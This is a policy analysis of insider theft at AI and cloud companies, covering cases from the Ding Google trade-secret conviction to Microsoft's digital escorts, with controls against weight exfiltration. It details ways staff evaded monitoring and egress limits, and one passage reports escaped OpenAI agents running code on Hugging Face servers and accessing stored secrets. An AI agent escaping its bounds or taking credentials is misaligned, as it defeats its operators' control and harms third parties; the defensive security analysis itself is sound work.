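No employee is publicly known to have copied the full weights of a closed frontier model. Insiders, meaning people who misuse access an organisation gave them, have taken chip designs, internal documents and customer records, and outsiders have used a restricted model through a contractor's login. The closest case to an insider theft of weights came in early 2024, when a compressed copy of an older model leaked from the French developer Mistral.

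Court papers and company statements describe eight cases in enough detail to compare them. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best documented because it went to trial. Several of the others are based on accusations that no court has tested.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs, the chips Google buys for AI work, run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job gave him permission to read confidential information about Google's AI hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it, so he didn't have to break into any system to reach it.

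Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those from Google's network. Google's software logged certain transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because a new PDF doesn't look like the confidential file it came from.

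The first four charges concerned designs for two generations of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, specifications for its GPU systems, and the software that distributes work across thousands of chips. A second indictment in 2025 expanded the case to seven categories of trade secrets, none of which included model weights.

The Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, shortly after the uploads began. He spent nearly five months in China starting that October, partly to help Rongshu raise money, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company.

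Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to China. Its systems also raised an alert if an account connected from one place while the same person's badge opened a door in another. But at the end of 2023, investigators reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China, so the door records wrongly placed him in the office.

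The badge scan could have exposed Ding if he had logged in from a Chinese address on the same day, since the two locations would not have matched. It is unclear whether the check for such mismatches failed or he avoided it, perhaps by routing his connection through the United States. Either way, Google was relying on a badge as evidence of where a person was, and he could give his badge to someone else.

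### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files, and Google evidently did not search its older logs for them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the engineer downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. The download therefore came after the affidavit. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

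On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google locked his laptop and only then reviewed the logs of his network activity, where it found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of material. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

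Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order, which MLex (2026) also quotes, the judge called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming". The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

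On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported restitution of more than $189,000 and a $25,000 fine, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

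### Which rule would have stopped Ding?

Deemed-export licensing is the most obviously relevant control because Ding is a Chinese national, but Google would probably have got permission for him. BIS had exempted some technology for advanced chips and rarely refused a licence for the rest. The permission might have come with useful conditions, such as keeping him away from chip designs he didn't need.

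Google could have set the same limits itself, for staff of any nationality. Two of the four original charges were about TPU designs, although he worked mainly on GPUs. Google said it restricted these secrets to people whose duties related to them, so either the restriction was loose or he needed the designs for his work. If he needed them, narrower permissions would have protected less, and Google would have had to control the copying.

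A rule about server location would have applied to almost none of what he did. He uploaded the files from Google's network to a Google Cloud account and later put them on a personal computer. The FBI stepped in before his flight to Beijing, so if he never opened the files abroad, there may have been no export.

His method would also have failed with weights, because nobody can paste a two-terabyte weight file into a notes application. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, and even with diagrams they would be tiny by comparison. The case is good evidence that permitted staff can steal documents over many months without anyone noticing, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same with weights.

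### Three accusations against employees

In February 2026 the Justice Department charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and one sister's husband, who worked at a chip company, with stealing trade secrets about processor security and sending them to Iran. Prosecutors alleged that one sister moved hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected this in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed an affidavit saying she had not shared the material outside the company. Ding signed a different affidavit four months later.

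Prosecutors said the defendants then began photographing screens instead of transferring files. On the night before a trip to Iran in December 2023, the same woman allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work computer. Photographing a screen leaves no trace in a network log, so the monitoring that had worked against the uploads could not detect the photographs. One of the three had reportedly become a US citizen and another a permanent resident. The deemed-export rule does not cover people with either status, although carrying controlled technology to Iran would still be an ordinary export.

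Stealing weights by photographing them would not work either. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, with each byte written as two characters, copying two terabytes would take 800 million photographs.

xAI sued one of its early engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to a personal system on 25 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and resigned three days later. xAI found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its security software. It said that Li then admitted taking files and trying to conceal it. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI.

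Seventeen days is far quicker than Google managed with Ding, but Li had already left by then. The alleged beneficiary was an American rival. Export controls are not meant to protect one US company from another, so neither a server-location rule nor a nationality-based licence requirement addresses this kind of theft. It may be the most common kind, since engineers in the industry often change employers.

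In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI added a camera in the room, and the FBI says this camera then filmed him checking behind the television. Staff later found a second recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet.

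OpenAI said it had no indication that the defendant had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets, and the complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

Alfozan is a Saudi national, and officials quickly described the case as a threat to national security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence to show that he was stealing trade secrets or to support speculation that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November, and that the government has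 asked to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

If the accusation is true, the case shows a weakness in rules that cover only weights. An engineer with no access to the weight files could still have learned a great deal about how OpenAI builds its models by recording the people who build them. A licence would not have helped much, because nobody had given him access to those conversations.

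### Remote workers with borrowed identities

North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies by using the identities of real Americans. The employer mails a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. An accomplice in the United States receives it, plugs it in and installs remote-control software, and the worker operates the laptop from abroad.

Christina Chapman ran such a house in Arizona. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 American companies, and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 found over 90 laptops. Chapman had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison, far longer than Ding's sentence.

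Most of these workers apparently wanted to earn wages for the North Korean government, but some had access to more valuable things. In a related case that the Justice Department announced in June 2025, somebody overseas used a laptop hosted in the United States to open files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. Some of the files were marked as controlled under arms-export rules.

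This fraud defeats rules based on location and rules based on nationality. The server and the laptop were in the right country, as they were in the case of Yuksel Senbol, the Florida contractor whose Turkish partner controlled a US computer remotely. An employer that checked nationality would have found an American, because the name and documents belonged to one. Meeting new staff in person and blocking remote-control software on company laptops would have made the scheme harder.

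### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to hand over customer data. The criminals got details of 69,461 customers, including addresses, partly masked bank account numbers and images of identity documents, which they could use to trick customers into sending them money. They demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

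The workers needed customer records to answer customers' questions, so their access was authorised. At least some of them worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company with a site in India. Customers alleged in a lawsuit that one TaskUs employee photographed records on a work screen.

In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring had detected individual workers viewing data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It recognised these incidents as one campaign only when the demand arrived. Attackers can bribe people who would have passed any background check when they were hired, and several people in the same office may accept.

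But the criminals did not get the private keys that control customers' money, because Coinbase had not given support staff access to them. Private keys are probably the closest thing an exchange has to model weights, since whoever copies one can use it anywhere. Coinbase protected them by restricting access, so it did not have to know which support workers would take a bribe.

### A contractor and Mythos Preview

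On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so effective at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group from a private online forum had started using the model on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models.

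The group misused an account at one supplier, but the credentials were not enough by themselves. The group also had to guess where Anthropic kept the model. According to Fortune (2026), it used information about Anthropic's past practices that outside hackers had taken from another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI developers.

According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the members used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the access had spread further, The Next Web reported. The group proved to Bloomberg that it had access by providing screenshots and a live demonstration. Nothing suggests that the group obtained the weights.

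Rules about nationality or server location would have been irrelevant. Anthropic could have limited the contractor's account to the models the contractor was evaluating, and looked for unexpected use of a model that very few people were supposed to have. The group apparently still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so if Anthropic was monitoring for such use, the monitoring had not worked after two weeks.

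### Leaks of actual weights

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the weights of an unreleased Mistral model to a public website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The customer had a legitimate copy, so the employee only had to post it. The model had about 70 billion weights and came close to GPT-4 on some tests, but Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed fairly openly.

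The leaked copy was quantised, meaning somebody had stored each weight with fewer bits to shrink the file. At 16 bits per weight, the model would have taken up about 140 gigabytes. The largest leaked version was under 50 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap USB stick. A thief may accept the slight loss in quality that quantising usually causes.

Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to about 500 gigabytes. Anyone setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system, should therefore assume that a thief will shrink the file first. To keep 500 gigabytes from leaving within six months, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second, a quarter of the cap needed for the full file.

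Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Meta had given the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week after the announcement someone posted them on an online message board. Meta never publicly identified the person, so the leak can't be classified with the other cases. It does show that a light check of applicants offers little protection when each approved person receives a full copy of the weights.

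Both companies had deliberately sent weights to people outside their control. Today's closed developers mostly give customers only model outputs, which removes this risk. The leaks are more relevant to cases where a developer deploys weights on a partner's machines.

### The eight cases side by side

The last column gives the rules that would have covered the conduct, whether or not they would have prevented it.

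| Case | Asset and where it was | Where the person was | Status | Was access authorised? | How the loss came to light | Rules that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip and software designs on Google's network | California, with trips to China | Employee | Yes | Investor pitch, then old logs | Nationality licence, narrower access, monitoring |
| Chip secrets and Iran (alleged) | Processor designs at Google and another company | United States, then Iran | Employees | Partly | Google's security systems | Export rule on carrying files abroad, nationality licence for some, monitoring |
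| xAI v. Li (alleged) | Confidential files on a work laptop | United States | Employee | Yes | Log review after 17 days | Narrower access, monitoring |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Conversations in an office | Same building | Employee | No | Staff found the device | Limits on entry to rooms, monitoring |
| North Korean workers | Internal systems of US companies | Abroad, through laptops in the US | Employees and contractors | Only under a false identity | Federal investigation | Server location, nationality licence, monitoring |
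| Coinbase | Customer records on company systems | Outside the US | Mostly contractors | Yes, for support work | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | Narrower access, monitoring |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted model, reached through a supplier | Not public | Contractor and outsiders | No | Press report | Narrower access, monitoring |
| Mistral | Weights held by a customer | Not public | Customer's employee | Yes, but not to publish | Weights appeared online | Narrower access |

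Moving the servers to another country would not have changed the outcome of any of these cases. The North Korean workers did break rules about where data could go, but their employers' servers were already in the right place. Knowing where the people were would have been more useful. Employers would have rejected the North Korean applicants, and Google would have questioned Ding much earlier.

The nationality licence does little better. It might have covered Ding and some of the defendants in the Iran case, but officials would probably have approved the licences. It failed to identify the North Korean workers, and it is irrelevant to a bribed support agent or an engineer leaving for a competitor. Three of the eight cases involve people with ties to China, Iran or North Korea, and states like these do recruit or pressure their citizens abroad, which is a fair reason to take foreign intelligence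 seriously. But a citizenship check is a poor way to find links to foreign intelligence, and Chhabria found no proof of any such link in Ding's case.

Limiting access has the best record, mostly because it kept people from getting the most sensitive material. Support staff at Coinbase could not reach the private keys, and the group using Mythos Preview apparently could not reach the weights. But some people need the sensitive files for their work, and the company would have to prevent them from copying those files, for example by requiring a second person to approve any transfer.

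Monitoring detected three of the losses, at least in part, but only after someone had taken something. That may be good enough for documents, because a company can sometimes recover a laptop before its owner passes on the contents, but recovering weights in time would take luck as well as speed.

### Outsiders who needed no insider

In late November 2023, hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that did not require a second form of identification. They used the account to reach the email of senior executives, and later used what they found to get into some source code. No Microsoft employee helped them, and they never had to visit a Microsoft building.

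Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the company's technology from employees' discussions of their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

In 2026, escaped AI agents built by OpenAI ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). This was an outside attack on Hugging Face, but the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and digital keys.

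For OpenAI it was closer to an insider case, since the company was running the agents itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats misbehaving AI and malicious staff as parallel threats and assesses both by means, motive and opportunity. It notes that internal models often have access to training systems and weights. Passport checks don't apply to a software agent, and the agent runs in the company's own data centre, so only limits on its permissions would work.

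Staff screening would have stopped none of these three intrusions. But a hacker who guesses a password gets whatever that account can reach, so giving fewer accounts access to the weights protects a company against outsiders as well as insiders. Egress limits also protect against both, unless the attacker finds a software flaw that bypasses them. This is a strong practical argument for controlling permissions before spending heavily on background checks.

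An insider starts with a valid account and knows where things are, while an outsider has to find a way in and may set off an alarm at each step.

### Undetected and undisclosed thefts

These cases show some of the ways insiders steal, but not how often they do, because a theft enters the record only if somebody detects it and makes it public. Ding pitched his company at a conference while Google still employed him. An agent working for a capable intelligence service would not do that, and so is much less likely to appear in the table.

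Disclosure is just as uneven. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 forum intrusion but not the public or the FBI, and the intrusion became widely known only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. Executives had reasoned that no customer data was involved and that the hacker had no links to a foreign government. Companies may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment, and a company that sues a former engineer may be more concerned about a rival than about security. Two of the eight cases come from Google, perhaps only because it keeps good logs and cooperates with prosecutors.

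The same problem affects the nationalities in the table. US investigators have looked especially hard for theft linked to China and other adversaries, so they will find more of it there whatever the true pattern is. Companies also do not publish how many people of each nationality had similar access and did nothing wrong.

No theft of closed frontier weights is known, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five leading developers have each guarded such weights for five years, for a total of 25 company-years without a known theft. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as three divided by 25, or 12% per company per year, even if every theft came to light. If only half of thefts came to light, the upper limit would be 24%. This calculation crudely assumes that each company-year carries the same independent risk, but 25 company-years would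 be a small sample even under better assumptions.

New reporting requirements will be of limited help. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. A copy made secretly for a foreign laboratory would probably not qualify. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, but to regulators rather than the public.

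Delaney and colleagues want developers to report their insider risks to regulators, including how many people have each level of access and records of security violations. They would keep these reports confidential because details of a company's defences could help a malicious employee. With those figures from several companies, a regulator could at least calculate the number of known violations per hundred people with access to the weights.

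## How cloud companies handle remote administrators

For more than a decade, cloud companies have run servers in one country with the help of administrators in another. Many customers, including governments and armed forces, insisted that their data stay in their own country. In the best-documented cases, the data mostly stayed where the company had promised to keep it, but people abroad could still read it or send instructions to the machines that held it.

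### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft, which runs much of the department's cloud, relies on engineers in India, China and Europe. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that the company had worked around this requirement for nearly a decade. The systems involved held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

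To fix something in a federal system, a Microsoft engineer in China could file a ticket. A "digital escort", a person in the United States with a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the system, so the engineer never logged in. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China each month.

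Microsoft used escorts mainly because of cost. Defense officials had suggested that the company hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the government, told ProPublica that the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said escorts also let the company get to market faster.

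Crowley had argued to officials that the government already bought software without knowing the nationality of everyone who wrote it. That is a fair point, but a supplier can test software for weeks before release, whereas an escort pasted commands into a live system during a call.

### Why escorts could miss a harmful command

Escorting began as a rule for buildings. Under US government guidelines for maintenance in restricted offices, an uncleared technician needs an escort who is both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's contractors emphasize clearance much more than technical skill. Insight Global advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and described specific technical skills as "nice to have", although it says it checks that its recruits have the skills they need.

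Even an untrained escort in a server room can see a technician pocket a disk, but an online escort sees only text and has to understand the code to know whether it is harmful. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave the example of a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh", which an escort would have no way of recognising. He said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. They probably did that reasonably well, since the engineers could not browse the system themselves, but this did little to stop an engineer from sending a harmful command.

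As further safeguards, Microsoft had an employee in the United States review requests through a process called Lockbox, checked code with automated tools, and logged activity. It would not explain in detail how Lockbox worked. One escort told ProPublica that someone would "absolutely" catch a malicious update, but perhaps not before it did damage.

Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer in China abused the arrangement. The Pentagon investigated, but it would not tell ProPublica whether it had found anything. The case is good evidence that keeping servers in the United States did not keep foreign staff away from them, but not of how often such access leads to theft.

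### A security plan that left out China

Microsoft says that it disclosed the escorts and that the government approved them. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. Two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". Officials accepted the plan, which didn't mention that these people could be foreigners or that some worked in China.

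An outside assessor, Kratos, had checked Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as the government's process allows, and Kratos denies that payment influences its findings. Microsoft demonstrated how escorting worked to Kratos but not to federal officials.

Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement outside the Pentagon, in a cloud that serves other parts of the government, including parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that federal reviewers had approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data. The reviewers' programme also set the security standard in the 2025 rule for storing model weights abroad, so a certificate under that rule might have missed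 similar gaps.

### What the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first report. In September 2025 the Pentagon limited this work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries", according to ProPublica. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give others access to. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

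Requiring qualified escorts is probably the most useful of these changes, and the most expensive. Someone who understands the code well enough to spot a malicious command could often do the repair alone, so using foreign engineers saves much less money.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. The September rules are looser, since an engineer in India can still work under escort. The department had said earlier that this might be acceptable, depending on the engineer's country, if the engineer could only view the system.

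Congress put a ban into law in December 2025. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a briefing for government contractors, says the ban covers direct and indirect access, even when a US citizen supervises. GovWin says it applies to citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated adversaries, whereas ProPublica says it applies to anyone based in those countries. A Chinese citizen living in Seattle would therefore be barred under GovWin's description but not under ProPublica's.

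### TikTok's servers and its staff in China

TikTok's engineers in China could read Americans' data, which the company had long said it stored in the United States, with a backup in Singapore. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, in which nine employees indicated that engineers in China had access to US data. One employee said that "everything is seen in China".

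TikTok then routed its US traffic to servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company, and put a separate US unit in charge of controlling access. In December 2022 its Chinese parent, ByteDance, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' data, including their IP addresses, while trying to find out who was leaking information to them. ByteDance dismissed two people in China and two in the United States, so a ban on access from China would have covered only half of those dismissed.

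Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) found that TikTok had stored Europeans' data on servers in the United States and Singapore while staff in China accessed it remotely, and it treated this access as a transfer of the data to China. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the decision as the first enforcement of the EU's transfer rules to concern remote access instead of storage.

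TikTok based its defence on server location, arguing that Chinese authorities could not lawfully force anyone to hand over data stored outside China. The regulator replied that when staff in China opened the data, computers in China processed it. TikTok's own assessment had concluded that parts of Chinese law fell short of European standards. The company says it has never received a request for European data from the Chinese authorities, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

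TikTok broke the law because it failed to verify and demonstrate in advance that the data would have equivalent protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not have to show that the Chinese government had obtained anything. US export law, by contrast, does not treat potential access as a release. The Irish approach makes more sense for model weights because nobody can recall them once someone has obtained them.

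The regulator fined TikTok €485 million over the transfers and €45 million for not properly telling users about them, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry. So a company's claim about server location can also be wrong, even when the company owns the servers.

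Ireland's High Court upheld the findings against TikTok in June 2026. But it cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). The regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference to the orders. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime. The judge ruled separately on the fines on 30 June.

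Stopping remote access is expensive once a company has organised its work around it. TikTok told the High Court in *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025) that complying would cost billions of euros, and PPC Land reported that thousands of employees in China would lose access. TikTok had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the number of employees makes a large cost plausible. An AI developer can avoid most of this cost by limiting access to its weights before its teams depend on that access.

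### Legal demands on cloud companies

Governments can also obtain data stored abroad through the company that controls it. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored.

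In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, but added that this had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded.

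The testimony shows that US law can reach data on a server in France, even one with French staff, if an American company controls it. It concerned what US law could require, so it is not evidence that American officials have taken French government data.

China has similar leverage over people on its territory. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that it would be hard for any Chinese citizen or company to meaningfully resist a direct request from the security forces. An American provider can challenge many orders in an independent court, although some come with secrecy requirements. Either government can still reach a foreign server by pressuring someone within its borders who has access to it.

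A few days after the French hearing, Microsoft announced Data Guardian, a service for European customers. Staff who live in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere, and the system records that access in a log designed to reveal tampering. This is much like digital escorting, except that the escorted engineers now include Americans. It has the same weakness if the European employees can't judge the engineers' commands, and it doesn't exempt the parent company from US court orders.

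France's SecNumCloud certification also restricts ownership, limiting any single non-European shareholder in a certified cloud company to 24% and all such shareholders together to 39%. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud technology under this scheme. This arrangement gives US authorities much less power over the operator, but Google still writes the software, so S3NS has to check Google's updates.

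### The Justice Department's data security programme

Since April 2025, the US Justice Department's data security programme (28 CFR Part 202) has regulated foreign staff's access to large collections of Americans' personal data and certain government-related data. It names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

Sales of such data to these countries or to "covered persons" are mostly illegal. Employment and vendor agreements that would give covered persons access are legal only if they meet security conditions. Suppose a hospital chain in Ohio hires an IT contractor in Shenzhen that could access the health records of more than 10,000 Americans. The chain has to meet the conditions even if it keeps every record in Ohio. The threshold is lower for more revealing data, for example 100 people for human genomic data.

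The programme defines access to include the ability to read or copy data, so a company can't wait to see whether the contractor does either. The company must also ignore its own security measures when working out whether the rule applies. Otherwise, it could exempt itself by deciding that its passwords were good enough.

Covered persons include companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons, and foreign individuals who work for such companies or mainly live in those countries. A French citizen who lives in Shanghai is therefore covered, but a Chinese citizen in California is not unless the Justice Department specifically designates them. This definition fits the risk of coercion better than the nationality test for deemed exports, because the police in Shanghai can question anyone who lives there. But it leaves out an American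 citizen in Shanghai, who faces much the same pressure.

The security conditions come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Companies must know which systems hold the data, verify users with a second form of identification or a long password, revoke access when people leave, and keep logs. They must also prevent covered persons from reading identifiable data, using a combination of measures such as encryption, masking and access limits. If they use encryption, they must store the keys separately from the data and outside any country of concern, and keep covered persons from accessing them.

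Under these conditions, the contractor in Shenzhen can maintain the hospital's machines but cannot read the records. The programme does not cover model weights as such. A similar rule for weights would be fairly easy to write, and would let a developer employ foreign administrators as long as they could not obtain usable weights.

### The parts of cloud access control

Cloud companies use several controls to keep administrators away from customer data. Each reduces some risks, but documented failures show that an attacker may get around it.

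Identity checks usually combine a password with a physical security key or a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. In 2023, hackers linked to China bypassed Microsoft's checks by using a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. They read senior US officials' email and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the signing key.

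Attackers can also take over a computer after the right person has logged in. In January 2022, hackers controlled the computer of a support engineer at a contractor for Okta, which sells login services. Okta said the hackers had control for 25 minutes and viewed two customers' accounts, but could not change settings or reset passwords. The limits on the engineer's account probably prevented a much worse breach.

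Temporary permission reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment. An administrator asks for access to do a particular job, and the permission expires after a few hours. If 200 administrators each need access for two hours a week, only two or three accounts are useful to a thief at any moment, on average, compared with all 200 if the administrators had permanent access.

The system that grants administrators temporary access is itself a valuable target. A hacker who broke into Uber in 2022 reportedly found an administrator's password for the company's privilege-management system in a file on its internal network. Temporary access also does little to stop a dishonest administrator who has a legitimate reason to request it from copying data while it lasts.

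Some cloud companies ask for a customer's approval before a support engineer opens the customer's data. Microsoft sells a version called Customer Lockbox, which prevents engineers from looking at data without the customer's knowledge during ordinary support work and lets the customer ask why access is necessary. Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions for some emergencies and for outside legal demands, so Customer Lockbox would not have changed Carniaux's answer to the French senators.

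Approval also works only if the support software enforces it. In December 2024, the US Treasury learned that hackers linked to China had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, its remote-support provider. The hackers used the key to override the service's security and reach Treasury workstations and unclassified documents. In the digital escort case, a person had to approve the work, but the government did not know what kind of access it had accepted.

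Session recording helps investigators find out who ran a command, and it may deter people who expect someone to check, but it does not block the command. Records are also sometimes missing. In 2023 the State Department detected the theft of its email because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs, which many other customers did not have. In September 2024 a software fault caused Microsoft to lose some customers' security logs over more than two weeks.

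The strictest designs give operators no way to log in to the machines that handle customer data. Amazon says its Nitro system, which runs most of its newer rented servers, works this way. Staff can perform only a fixed set of maintenance tasks, through software that checks and records each request. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims. The review is useful evidence about the design, but less useful evidence about possible mistakes in the code.

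A design without logins would have made most digital escort sessions impossible, because the escorts would have had nowhere to paste the commands. But somebody still has to write and install the software. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers received it. In 2022, the security firm Orca disclosed a flaw in Glue, another Amazon service, that could have given an attacker access to other customers' data without help from an Amazon employee. Amazon fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone other than Orca had exploited it.

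### From customer data to model weights

Like cloud administrators, most people who maintain AI servers can do their jobs without reading the files, so temporary permission and designs without logins should work similarly for them. Cloud administrators can also put weights at risk directly, because major AI developers run models on machines rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

Case-by-case approval is harder to apply to AI researchers than to support engineers. A bank may go months without a support engineer opening its files, so it has time to consider each request. An AI researcher may need to load a model many times a day to test or retrain it. A colleague who had to approve every use would soon start approving requests without reading them, much as escorts pasted commands they did not understand. Approval makes more sense for sending weights outside the protected systems,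 which should happen far less often.

Weights are easier than personal data to protect from someone who can only view a system, because a weight file is far too large to photograph, while a photograph of a single medical record can do harm. The Pentagon's idea of letting foreign engineers view a system without operating it would work better for weights than for TikTok's user data, where viewing was the problem. An engineer who watches a session could still learn how the company's network and defences work, which would help with a later attack.

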